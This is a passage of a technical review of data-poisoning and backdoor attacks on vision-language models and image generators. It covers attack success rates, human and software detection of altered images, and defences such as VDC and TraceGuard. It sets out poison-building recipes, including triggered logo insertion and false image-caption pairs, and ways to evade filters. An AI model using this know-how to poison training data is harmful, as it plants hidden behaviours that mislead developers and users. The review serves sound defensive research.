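In the main experiment, the attacker wants the model to mistake people for dogs. One poisoned model described a triggered photograph of three people at a dining table as three dogs sharing a meal. The attack succeeded on LLaVA about 60% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2% and close to 80% at 4%. At 5%, the success rate was 83.6% to 87.7% across four models and two tasks. Earlier clean-label attacks, designed for classifiers, stayed below 15% in the same tests. The backdoor lowered LLaVA's question-answering score from 78.2 to 74.9.

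Shadowcast reached 56% to 66% in these tests but 0% in *BackdoorVLM*, which explains that Shadowcast was designed to confuse similar things, not things from different categories. People and dogs are hardly similar either, so the different poisoning rates and implementations must also matter. Neither result is good evidence of how well Shadowcast does at its original task of confusing one politician with another.

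*CBV* describes its poisons as nearly indistinguishable from clean pictures and supports this with examples and with scores such as SSIM and LPIPS, but nobody asked people to judge them. The paper's measurements suggest otherwise. SSIM was about 0.7, and the average PSNR was between 22.8 and 24.0, depending on which model chose the region. That PSNR is similar to the 23.5 for an added object covering 5% of the picture in the earlier comparison of four changes to one photograph.

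A change that large can still look natural, which is *CBV*'s stated aim, but similarity scores can't show that it does. The attack also redraws the part of the picture that matters most for recognition. That part is usually the main subject, where people are most likely to notice a flaw.

### Logos as the payload

Logo poisoning differs from all these attacks because the attacker wants the model to reproduce the visible content itself. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack called silent branding, which places logos in an image generator's training pictures. The generator then draws the logos in its own pictures without being prompted to. The attack uses no trigger or backdoor, and the model learns that things in pictures tend to carry the logo.

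A reviewer has little reason to reject a picture in which an attacker has added a logo to a mug or T-shirt, because real ones carry logos too. A caption such as "a man holding a mug" remains correct, if incomplete. The logo's frequency reveals the poisoning. If a brand normally appears in one picture in a thousand and the attacker raises this to one in fifty, a reviewer who looks at 200 pictures will see it about four times, which may not seem odd to someone who isn't counting.

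Braun and colleagues combine logos with a trigger word and matching text. Their attack is aimed at models that produce both pictures and text, and they make the poisons as follows:

1. An image generator draws an ordinary scene, such as a bus shelter with a poster.
2. The same generator edits a logo into the scene, in this case onto the poster.
3. A language model works the trigger into a prompt for the picture and writes a text to go with the logo, such as praise or a link.

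Each set of three yields two training pairs. One teaches the model to draw the logo when the prompt contains the trigger, and the other teaches it to write the attacker's text after a picture with the logo. Since the model's own picture becomes part of its input, a prompt containing the trigger leads it to draw the logo and then write the text. Braun and colleagues made 500 poisoned pictures for each of three symbols: an invented pear logo, a rainbow flag and an anarchy sign. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 63.1% of the time on average against Janus-Pro.

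The generator reportedly blends the logo naturally into a suitable place. A poster in a bus shelter is about the easiest place to do this, because people expect posters to advertise something. The text may be harder to get past a reviewer, who would probably accept a description of the poster but might question praise for the brand.

Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, consider visible branding unstealthy because users may notice the logo in the pictures they receive. They may, but a user who sees a logo on a mug has not discovered an attack, and the developer has already trained the model by then. The paper's alternative is to hide an almost invisible logo in a picture. If the user later edits the picture with another model, that model may draw the logo in full. The hidden logo differs from its surroundings by as little as two colour steps out of 255, and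 the paper cites research on the contrast that human eyes can detect as evidence that people are unlikely to see it.

When the hidden logo was Mercedes-Benz's, the editing model drew it 45% of the time if the user asked for a car and 4% if the user asked for a bag. Across six logos, the attack succeeded 44.4% of the time when the attacker ran the image service and 32.2% when the attacker distributed an altered image generator. In both cases the attacker controls the model that makes the first picture, so the attack is not a way to get poisons past a dataset reviewer.

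### Pictures and text that are false together

The logo pairs made by Braun and colleagues are almost jointly false, because the scene is artificial and the text agrees with it. But an invented bus shelter with a pear on its poster is still a good example of a bus shelter. An image-text pair misleads a model about the facts only if the text refers to a particular thing. For example, an attacker could edit a large crack into a photograph of a well-known bridge and add a caption that names the bridge and mentions the damage. A model trained on enough such pairs might learn that the bridge is cracked.

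Attackers could make plausible pairs with existing tools. Zhong and colleagues made some of their contradictory pairs by replacing an object in the picture and keeping the original question. An attacker who also changed the question and answer to match the new picture would have a consistent pair that passes an automated comparison of image and text. The studies described here don't test how many such pairs it takes to teach a model a false fact.

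To notice an edit, a reviewer would have to know the bridge or look up another photograph of it. Even then, a difference between the photographs would not prove that someone had edited one of them, because bridges get damaged and repaired, and unpoisoned datasets contain many old pictures.

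## What tests with human reviewers have found

Many researchers who describe their altered images as natural have little evidence from human viewers. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed work on unrestricted adversarial examples and found that many papers ignored image quality and others relied on automatic measures. Papers that used human judges usually left out details needed to repeat the test.

Four studies describe their human tests well enough to compare. Nguyen and Tran tested warps as triggers for backdoor attacks, and Wang and colleagues tested added objects as triggers. The other two studies, by Bhattad et al. and Fazlija et al., tested adversarial examples.

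### Pairs shown for three seconds

Bhattad and colleagues tested their colour attack, cAdv, and their texture attack, tAdv, on 598 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw an altered photograph and a genuine one together for three seconds, then chose which was realistic. At least ten workers judged each pair, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds.

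Workers who could not see any difference would choose the altered picture half the time. In the tests by Bhattad and colleagues, workers chose it 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, and the researchers concluded that people had a hard time telling the pictures apart. They call these figures averages, but in their own results each is the score for that attack's best setting. Across all settings, the scores ranged from 42.7% to 47.6% for colour and from 40.6% to 43.3% for texture.

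A bigger problem is that the test barely detected changes that should have been easy to see. For comparison, the researchers made pictures with strong noise, with an average L∞ norm of 0.347, eleven times the common budget of 8/255. Workers still chose the noisy picture 33.2% of the time.

The pairing probably explains this. Each attack had 200 altered pictures but 600 different pairs, so a typical altered picture must have been paired with several genuine ones, mostly of other scenes. Workers' choices depended heavily on the subject. Even with faint noise, they preferred the altered picture 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. For cAdv, the figures were 65% and 30%. With three seconds to choose, workers may have just picked the nicer photograph, and choices made that way push every attack's score towards 50%.

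### Road signs and dog harnesses

Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of German road signs, made an altered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught 40 people how the attack worked and what it did to a picture. Each person then said whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers for each attack.

Participants mistook 38.6% of warped signs for genuine ones, but only 2.3% of signs with added reflections. They also wrongly rejected 17.4% of genuine signs in the warp test and 13.1% in the reflection test. They had an advantage that dataset reviewers normally lack, because the set included the original of every altered sign. Someone who remembered a round sign could become suspicious on seeing a slightly flattened version of it.

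To test added objects, Wang and colleagues mixed ten photographs of dogs with inserted harnesses and ten of dogs wearing real ones. If only the altered dogs had worn harnesses, participants could have simply looked for harnesses. Forty people judged all 20 pictures after learning about the attack. The fooling rate was 58.5% on the inserted harnesses and 44.0% on the real ones.

This is the fairest comparison in the four tests, because a reviewer also has to compare an object with real objects of the same kind. But it covers only ten altered pictures, and the attack keeps only pictures that a vision-language model has checked for a natural-looking object.

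### Separating skill from suspicion

A fooling rate depends both on how well people can tell altered pictures from genuine ones and on how readily they call a picture altered. Someone who accepts every picture has a fooling rate of 100% on altered pictures and zero on genuine ones, whatever the pictures look like. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to measure these two factors separately.

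The theory assumes that each picture strikes the viewer as odd to some degree. Genuine pictures vary in oddness along a bell curve, and altered pictures vary along a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards greater oddness. The viewer rejects every picture above some threshold. A suspicious viewer sets a low threshold and a trusting one a high threshold, but neither choice moves the curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the viewer's *sensitivity*, written d′:

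d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of altered pictures the viewer rejects, and F is the share of genuine pictures the viewer rejects. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A viewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell altered pictures from genuine ones. With equal numbers of each and a well-placed threshold, a viewer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and a viewer with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time.

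For the warped signs, H is 1 − 0.386 = 0.614 and F is 0.174, so

d′ = z(0.614) − z(0.174) = 0.29 + 0.94 = 1.23

The table applies the same calculation to the other published rates.

| Test | Change | Altered pictures accepted | Genuine pictures rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran, road signs | Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 |
| | Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| | Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
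| | Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, dogs | Inserted harness | 58.5% | 44.0% | −0.1 |
| | Warp | 42.3% | 28.5% | 0.8 |
| | Blended picture | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.2 |

A d′ of 1.2 means that briefed people could detect, though not reliably, the warped pictures that Nguyen and Tran call undetectable by humans. The lower figure for dogs fits the earlier evidence about shapes, because a dog has no circles or straight edges whose exact form everyone knows.

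Participants detected reflections about as easily as patches, although the attack was meant to make the reflections look natural. However, participants had just learned about the attack, so they were unlikely to attribute the reflections to a window. The d′ of 3.1 therefore shows only that people can see these reflections.

Participants accepted 58.5% of the inserted harnesses as real and 56.0% of the real ones, a difference too small to show that the inserted ones looked more real. If all 800 answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for d′ would run from about −0.24 to 0.11. The true uncertainty is larger because each person gave 20 answers and each picture received 40. The test also used only ten inserted harnesses, and another ten might have been easier to spot.

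Pair tests need a slightly different formula, because the viewer can compare two pictures:

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

The test by Bhattad and colleagues gives about 0.09 for colour and 0.24 for texture. But the strong noise scores only 0.61, half the score of the warps that Nguyen and Tran designed to be hard to notice. These figures are too low to compare with those in the table.

### Six attacks rated by 346 people

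Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants online and assigned a separate group of 50 to 74 people to each of six attacks. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each participant rated 50 genuine and 50 altered ImageNet photographs, one at a time and in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

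The briefing described filters, recoloured areas and added or removed objects, and told participants to count unusual or unnatural colours as modifications. It also warned that genuine pictures might be low quality and that indoor lighting can make colours look odd.

Three of the attacks change colours: the hue shift by Hosseini and Poovendran, cAdv, and Natural Color Fool. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, AdvPP sharpens edges and slightly deforms the background, and ACA redraws the whole picture, so the result only vaguely resembles the original.

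| Attack | Success against the target model | Average rating, genuine | Average rating, altered | Altered pictures accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 49% |
| Hue shift | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 31% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 28% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 20% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 11% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 10% |

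The last column follows from the averages. Suppose that participants gave a share p of the altered pictures a rating of +1 or +2, which amounts to accepting them. The remaining ratings cannot be lower than −2, so

average ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2), and therefore p ≤ (average + 2) / 3

For cAdv, p is at most (−1.67 + 2) / 3, or 11%. The true shares are probably lower, since they would reach the limit only if nobody chose −1, 0 or +2.

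Participants spent about eight seconds on each picture in the AdvPP and ACA groups, compared with six or seven in the others. These two attacks also left participants least sure about the genuine pictures. Across all the groups, people who finished faster tended to judge the pictures better.

Fazlija and colleagues' figures suggest a trade-off between fooling the model and convincing people, although the researchers themselves see no correlation. Apart from cAdv, the attacks rank in exactly the opposite order on the two measures. Six attacks are too few to settle the question, but the pattern makes sense, because a larger change is more likely to mislead a model and easier for a person to see.

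### Testing whether two averages are close enough

Most statistical tests look for a difference between two averages. A study with eight participants can easily miss a large difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the altered pictures look as real as the genuine ones.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a tolerance, here 0.2 rating points, and the researcher has to show that the data contradict this. There are two possibilities to rule out:

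- genuine average − altered average > 0.2
- genuine average − altered average < −0.2

The researcher tests each of the two hypotheses separately and calls the averages equivalent only after rejecting both at the 5% level. Fazlija and colleagues also used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pictures, since each participant saw a different random selection of pictures.

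All six attacks failed the equivalence test because the data could not rule out a gap larger than 0.2 points. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that the pictures look different, since a small, noisy study would fail too. Here, however, the p-value for ruling out such a gap was 1.000 in every case, which means that the opposite one-sided test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been highly significant. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance.

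The researchers based the tolerance on chance variation between groups of participants. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from their first three experiments and measured how far the average rating of genuine pictures moved. It moved by up to 0.19 points in either direction, which they rounded to 0.2. A wider gap may still be acceptable to an attacker. If reviewers reject only pictures they feel sure about, they might reject very few poisons even when the poisons' average rating is half a point below that of genuine pictures.

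In a seventh study, 50 people rated pictures from a variant of the attack that won the 2021 ImageNet competition. This attack searches for the smallest change that works and does not need access to the target model. It produced only 108 successful pictures from 2,966 attempts. Their average rating was −0.52, against 0.49 for genuine pictures, so they also failed the equivalence test.

### Two verdicts on cAdv

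In a pair test by Bhattad and colleagues, people chose cAdv pictures over genuine ones almost half the time, but participants in the later study rated cAdv pictures close to "definitely modified". The statistics do not explain this conflict. In the later study, the gap between the ratings of genuine and altered pictures, divided by the ratings' typical spread, is about 2.5 standard deviations, which is roughly comparable to d′. The pair test gives about 0.1, and no choice of tolerance could reconcile the two figures.

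The attack's settings don't explain it either. Fazlija and colleagues used the values that Bhattad and colleagues recommended, and a version with those values scored 47.3% in the pair test.

The pictures probably differed a good deal. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier and succeeded almost every time. Fazlija and colleagues attacked one trained to resist norm-bounded changes, and used photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. An attack has to change the colours more to make that classifier get those photographs wrong. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their pictures looked worse than the examples in the original papers, and add that authors may also have picked their examples strategically.

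Fazlija and colleagues also went through their genuine photographs by hand and removed or cropped any with watermarks, coloured borders, filters or discolouration. This made the experiment cleaner, but it removed the innocent oddities that could hide a poison. In an ordinary dataset, a reviewer who sees a strange tint has to consider that the photographer may have chosen it. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the unavoidable flaws in AI-generated training pictures make triggers harder to identify.

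The task also made cAdv easier to catch in the later study. Participants had about six seconds to view one picture and were told to look for unnatural colours. Workers in the pair test had three seconds to view two pictures, often of different subjects, and had to pick the realistic one.

The rating study is the stronger evidence about the pictures it used. The 47.6% from the pair test is weak evidence, because that test could hardly detect strong noise. But nobody has shown that people judging pictures one at a time would rate cAdv pictures made against an ordinary classifier as poorly, so the method's results may usually look more natural than the low ratings suggest.

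### Smaller tests from 2026

DiffAttack also fooled reviewers more often in another laboratory's test. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw one picture at a time and said whether it was original or modified. They called 57.0% of the DiffAttack pictures original, whereas the ratings collected by Fazlija and colleagues imply an acceptance rate of at most 20%.

The 57.0% is well below the 91.5% of genuine pictures that the same people called original, so the attack was less successful than a figure above half suggests. Their d′ was about 1.2, the same as for the warped road signs. The paper's own attack was easier to spot, with 19.0% of its images called original and a d′ of about 2.3. The researchers treat the results as a rough indication because there were only eight participants.

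Faint noise is a useful comparison because it is meant to be invisible rather than to look ordinary. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean pictures, knowing that some contained noise. They caught 42% of the altered pictures when each colour value could change by up to 16 out of 255, and 27.4% when it could change by up to 8. They also mislabelled more of the clean pictures at the lower limit, so the drop from 42% to 27.4% understates how much worse they became at telling the two apart.

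### Software as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack with human reviewers at about £215 ($293), and checked whether software could do the same test for less.

They scored each attack with eight automatic measures of image quality. On each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none, so the maximum total was 40. They also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, the participants' instructions and had it rate every picture separately on the scale the participants used. The GPT-4o ratings would cost at most about $4.90 per attack.

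| Attack | Average human rating, altered | Points from automatic measures | Average GPT-4o rating, altered | Altered pictures GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 17 | 0.50 | 29% |
| Hue shift | −1.06 | 21 | −0.91 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 11 | −0.63 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 21 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 19 | −1.41 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 31 | −1.50 | 95% |

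Natural Color Fool ranked first by a wide margin on the automatic measures, although people found it the least convincing. AdvPP, which people found the most convincing, ranked second to last on those measures.

Several of these measures compare whole collections of pictures. The *Fréchet distance*, for example, measures how much a network's responses to the altered pictures, taken together, differ from its responses to the genuine ones. A network trained to recognise what a picture shows may respond to a purple wall much as it would to an ordinary one, because both are walls.

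The number of pictures may also have distorted the ranking. The Fréchet distance tends to come out too high when a collection is small, and the researchers could use only the pictures that fooled the target model. Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 of these and the best distance, 147. AdvPP had about 240 and the worst, 1,865. Apart from cAdv, the distances rise steadily as the number of pictures falls. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how often an attack succeeds rather than how its pictures look.

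Measures that compare each picture with its original did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 of them, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The best overall was TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to judge quality. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but −0.06 for cAdv, so an attacker who used it to pick the most believable cAdv pictures would do no better than chance.

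GPT-4o ranked the attacks in roughly the same order as people did, and recognised 96% of genuine pictures as genuine. It did well on the crude attacks but missed most of the AdvPP pictures. Its average rating for those was on the "real" side of the scale, while people leaned towards "modified". An attacker would prefer the kind of picture that GPT-4o missed. Fazlija and colleagues recommend the model only as a first screen. GPT-4o is now old, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models would catch.

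### Conditions that no test reproduces

Participants in all four tests knew that some pictures were altered, and in three tests the researchers also taught them what to look for. The workers who judged pairs were not taught this, but they had to pick one picture from each pair as the realistic one, whereas a reviewer of training data can usually accept both.

Sensitivity gives a rough idea of what a more trusting reviewer would catch. Suppose that the reviewer wants to keep the dataset and so rejects only 1% of genuine pictures. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives

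z(H) = z(F) + d′ = −2.33 + d′

With the d′ values from the road signs, this reviewer would catch about 14% of warps and 79% of reflections, compared with 61% and 98% in the actual test. With the value for dog harnesses, the reviewer would catch about 1%, the same as the share of genuine pictures they would reject. These estimates are generous because they assume that a reviewer who hasn't heard of the attack, and may be busy checking captions, is as sensitive as a participant who has just learned how it works.

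Poisons are also much rarer in training data than in these experiments, where half the pictures were altered. Participants who have just seen several warped signs know what a warp looks like and expect more, but a reviewer who has passed 300 ordinary photographs has neither that practice nor much reason to expect anything unusual. The closest thing to a test with rare poisons used sentences instead of pictures. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six PhD students who had studied the attack searched 100 sentences containing one poison, and two of the students found it. The paper draws no conclusions from this result.

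None of the four tests showed participants a label or caption, which matters most for the harnesses. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, each poison is labeled "Maltese dog" whatever breed it shows, so a reviewer who knows dogs could reject a picture of a Labrador even if the harness looked convincing. The near-zero d′ applies only to the picture without its label. An accurate caption might have the opposite effect by making an odd picture more believable, but these tests can't show how large either effect is.

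### From adversarial examples to poisons

Warps, reflections and inserted harnesses are triggers, so those two tests used the kind of pictures an attacker would put into a training set. The cAdv, tAdv and diffusion pictures are adversarial examples, and how far their results apply to poisons depends on whether people accepted or rejected them.

If reviewers accept an image that was altered to fool a model, they would also accept it as a poison, because it looks the same whatever it is for. Their rejection of such an image is weaker evidence about poisons, because fooling a robust model can require a garish change. A trigger only has to be learnable, so the attacker can use a milder version of the same change and add more poisons if the model doesn't learn it.

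The hue shift's average rating was −1.06, but the attack had up to 1,000 tries at each picture, with stronger changes allowed in later tries. Jiang and colleagues' colour trigger applies a single shift, and they kept the results close to the original pictures. None of the participants in these tests saw that trigger, and the hue shift's ratings probably overstate how suspicious the trigger looks.

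A poisoner can also be more selective than Fazlija and colleagues, who drew at random from all the pictures that fooled the model, including the ugly ones. Someone who needs 200 poisons can make 2,000 and keep the best tenth. Even an attack with a poor average rating may produce enough believable pictures for that, but the published averages don't show how many.

A trigger must be similar enough across pictures for the model to learn it. Adversarial examples don't have this limit, so cAdv can recolour an umbrella in one photograph and a wall in the next. Some of what makes an adversarial example believable, such as changing only the colours that could plausibly be different in that scene, may therefore be hard to turn into a trigger.

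## Finding poisons that look normal

A reviewer may see nothing wrong with a photograph of a dog with a poppy, but the developer can still compare the image with its label, the rest of the dataset, and the behavior of a trained model. Each comparison relies on the attacker having left a particular kind of trace.

### Does the picture match its label?

Most of the colour and object triggers described earlier come with wrong labels, and software can look for wrong labels in every example instead of a sample. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, built a cleaner that does this in three steps:

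1. A language model writes four to six questions from the label alone. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed for flying. The software adds two general requests, such as a request to describe the picture.
2. A vision-language model answers from the picture.
3. The software compares these answers with the ones the label implies, and removes the example if fewer than half agree.

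On CIFAR-10, VDC found 99.9% of the poisons, averaged over six attacks, and wrongly removed 2.75% of the clean pictures. Models trained on the remaining pictures gave the attacker's answer for 1.6% of triggered inputs, compared with 98.0% without cleaning. The detection rate hardly varied between triggers, which included a patch, a blended picture and a warp, because none of VDC's questions is about the trigger.

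On pictures of ten dog breeds, VDC still found 98.7% of the poisons and removed 4.1% of the clean pictures. It would probably catch the dogs with inserted harnesses that people could not tell from real ones, because their labels name the wrong breed, but Zhu and colleagues did not test inserted objects.

The method needs labels that a vision-language model can check. The model probably cannot tell whether a face belongs to a particular employee, or whether a convincing generated face is "real", since GPT-4o missed most of the best fakes in the test by Fazlija and colleagues. The method also needs six to eight answers per picture, or several million for a dataset of a million pictures. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsuitable for clean-label poisons, because the pictures in these poisons match their labels.

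### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, argue that any check of one pair at a time has this weakness. A few poisons can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Roughly,

influence of a pattern = share of the poisons that carry it × their average push towards the attacker's goal

A poison can look normal and still contribute to both factors. An attacker who reduces those factors weakens the attack, so Li, Xiao and colleagues search the dataset for traces of the shared pattern.

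Their filter, TraceGuard, uses CLIP to compute six numbers for each example. One of them measures whether similar pictures have similar texts:

support(i) = (1/k) × Σ similarity(text i, text j), summed over the k pictures j most similar to picture i

Here k is 10. The method can help detect poisons such as Shadowcast's altered photographs of Biden. If CLIP represents one of these much like a photograph of Trump, its nearest neighbours will have captions about Trump, while its own caption names Biden. The pair's support is then low, even though a person would find nothing wrong with it.

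Other numbers measure how often a short phrase recurs in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text more like those of its neighbours. TraceGuard combines the six numbers into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top tenth. It looks for a clear gap in these counts to decide how many examples to remove, so it doesn't need to know the poisoning rate. It then uses uncommon phrases shared by the suspicious examples to find others.

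TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples across 19 attacks. VDC removed an average of 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples. The table shows four attacks described earlier.

| Attack | The poisoned pair | Poisons removed by VDC | Clean examples removed by VDC | Poisons removed by TraceGuard | Clean examples removed by TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
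| BadSem | Text contradicts the picture | 32.4% | 10.7% | 99.2% | 5.3% |
| Concept-guided | Fixed phrase added to a correct caption | 14.8% | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shadowcast | Accurate caption, faintly altered picture | 14.0% | 23.4% | 100% | 7.4% |
| CBV | Original caption, partly redrawn picture | 8.0% | 10.6% | 90.0% | 5.8% |

For Shadowcast and CBV, VDC removed a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean examples, so deleting examples at random would have worked better.

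TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons in one attack on CLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. The CBV result is less reassuring than it looks, because that attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time in this test even without a defence. In a test of different poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four rates below 5%.

An attacker who knows about the filter can vary the wording. In an attack on image search, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poisons removed to 12.7% and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another attack, changing both the pictures and the text hid 99% of the poisons but cut the attack's success without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. The second result supports the argument that hiding the shared pattern weakens an attack, but the first shows that an attacker can sometimes hide enough of it to do better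 against the filter.

### Which false pairs these checks can catch

VDC is well suited to contradictory pairs when the text is a simple label. It does worse when the text is a whole sentence with one wrong detail, because most of its questions may still get the expected answers.

An embellished pair passes VDC if the original caption is accurate, but TraceGuard's phrase count can find a repeated advertisement or link. Slanted captions are harder to find because they can make the same point in different words and share no unusual phrase.

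A false image with a matching false caption is the hardest to catch, because neither method checks the caption against the facts. In the earlier example of the cracked bridge, VDC would detect no mismatch between the picture and caption. TraceGuard might flag the pair because the captions of similar photographs don't mention a crack, but it could flag genuine photographs of new damage for the same reason.

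*Vis-Poison* (2026) tested the nearest equivalent outside training. Its attack puts edited pictures with false details into a collection that a model searches when it answers questions. The defence had an AI model caption each picture, then screened the caption for malicious instructions and checked its claims on the web. This blocked only 22.8% of the edited pictures, because captions often described the scene generally and omitted the altered detail. A training caption that states the false detail would give a fact-checker more to check, but this would help only if the web has a reliable answer.

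### A feature that predicts the answer too well

The developer can also count the features that pictures with the same answer share. Suppose a dataset contains 20,200 pictures, 200 of which have the same answer and show a red flower. Flowers also appear in 1% of the other 20,000 pictures.

| | Flower | No flower |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's answer | 200 | 0 |
| Any other answer | 200 | 19,800 |

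A reviewer who checks 200 random pictures will see about four flowers and probably not find them suspicious. If the reviewer sorts the pictures by answer instead, the first ten with the attacker's answer will all contain a flower. If flowers were unrelated to the answer, the chance of this would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

A useful measure is the *lift*, the feature's share among pictures with the answer divided by its share among the others. Here the lift is 100% / 1% = 100.

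The developer doesn't know in advance to look for flowers, so software has to try many combinations of object and answer. With 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 answers, there are a million combinations. If each object appears in 1% of pictures, three pictures in a row would all contain the object by chance for about one of these combinations. Ten in a row almost never would, so a few more pictures are enough to rule out chance.

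Genuine correlations are a bigger problem, because poisons mixed with honest examples can have a similar lift. If 40% of dog pictures show a collar but only 1% of other pictures do, collars have a lift of 40. In the earlier experiment with flowers and dog breeds, about 44% of the target class were poisons. If 1% of the honest pictures also contained a flower, the lift would be about 45. If 10% of the chief executive's photographs were poisons with sunglasses, and 1% of all the other pictures showed sunglasses, the lift would be only 11. Someone who often wears sunglasses could easily have a higher lift without any poisoning.

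The number alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to ask why the feature and the answer go together. Collars appear in pictures labeled "dog" because dogs wear them, but a flower has no obvious reason to accompany a refusal to answer. The developer can also train a model, add the flower to clean pictures and see whether the answers change. If they do, the model relies on the flower. This doesn't prove that an attacker taught it to, because models also learn such shortcuts from unpoisoned data.

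Developers who automatically remove every example that shows a strong correlation lose clean data. On collections with no poisons, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples when the data came from one source and 20% when it came from several.

Counting also works only for features that the software can recognise. An object detector may list poppies and sunglasses but not a slight warp. A colour cast can show up in the average colour of a class, but so can an ordinary background, such as the grass behind golf carts.

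Some filters look for unusual groups in a network's internal responses rather than for named features. Jiang and colleagues tested one of these, Spectral Signature, on 5,000 clean pictures and 500 with their colour shift, but the two groups' scores overlapped too much to separate them. The researchers suggest that a patch strongly affects a few neurons, while a change to the whole picture affects most of them. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when a vision-language model is trained to prefer one answer over another. Three filters based on CLIP's responses struggled to tell the poisoned pictures from clean ones.

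### Searching the trained model for a trigger

A developer who already has a suspicious model can search for its trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method, looks for a pattern that makes the model assign any clean picture to a given class. It combines the picture x with a pattern p:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask m has a value from 0 to 1 at each position, which sets how much the pattern replaces the picture there. The search minimizes the sum of m separately for each class. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the method reports a backdoor.

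This suits a patch, because a square three pixels wide in a thumbnail 32 pixels wide needs a mask with a total of 9, whereas a faint tint over the whole thumbnail, with m = 0.1 everywhere, has a total of about 102. No single pattern can reproduce the colour trigger exactly either, because the formula adds m × (p − x), which depends on each pixel's original colour, while the trigger adds the same t to every pixel.

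Jiang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse gave their poisoned model a suspicion score close to that of a clean model and below the usual alarm level. Wang and colleagues insert flowers that differ from picture to picture, and they expect this variation to hinder detection, but their main comparison of defences doesn't include Neural Cleanse.

Other methods examine a suspicious input instead of searching for a trigger. STRIP blends the input with clean pictures and raises an alarm if the model keeps giving the same answer. A patch may survive blending, but mixing a recoloured picture equally with a clean one halves the colour shift:

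½ × (x + t) + ½ × z = ½ × (x + z) + ½ × t

The model's answers to recoloured pictures then varied about as much as its answers to clean ones. Heat maps of the areas that most influence an answer did not help either, because they highlighted the middle of the picture with or without the colour shift. Inserted objects are easier to find this way. Wang and colleagues found that the heat map stayed on the flower even after blurring or printing. But the developer needs a triggered picture to make such a map.

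### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

Some defences try to prevent or remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on models trained with 5% poisons. The table gives the attack success rates with dog pictures.

| Defence | Main idea | Chequered patch | Red flower | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.6% | 95.7% | 89.7% |
| ABL | During training, single out examples that the model learns unusually fast and make it forget them | 1.9% | 64.7% | 73.9% |
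| ANP | Remove neurons that react badly to small disturbances of the network | 0% | 16.2% | 60.2% |
| DDE | Remove neurons with unusual patterns of activity | 5.4% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | Remove neurons according to their average activity, then retrain | 6.1% | 18.4% | 26.5% |
| i-BAU | Find changes that mislead the model and train it to resist them | 1.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |

All five nearly eliminated the patch, so a developer who tested only that trigger would have thought them about equally good. ABL assumes that a model learns poisons faster than clean examples. This is plausible for a patch that is identical in every picture, but a model probably takes longer to learn flowers of many shapes and sizes.

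DDE's failure has less to do with natural objects. It also left three attacks with subtle triggers, including the warp, at 88% or more.

The most successful defence, i-BAU, lowered the harness model's accuracy on clean pictures from 90.1% to 79.2%. The flower model no longer gave the attacker's answer to most triggered pictures, but it named the right breed in only 49% of them.

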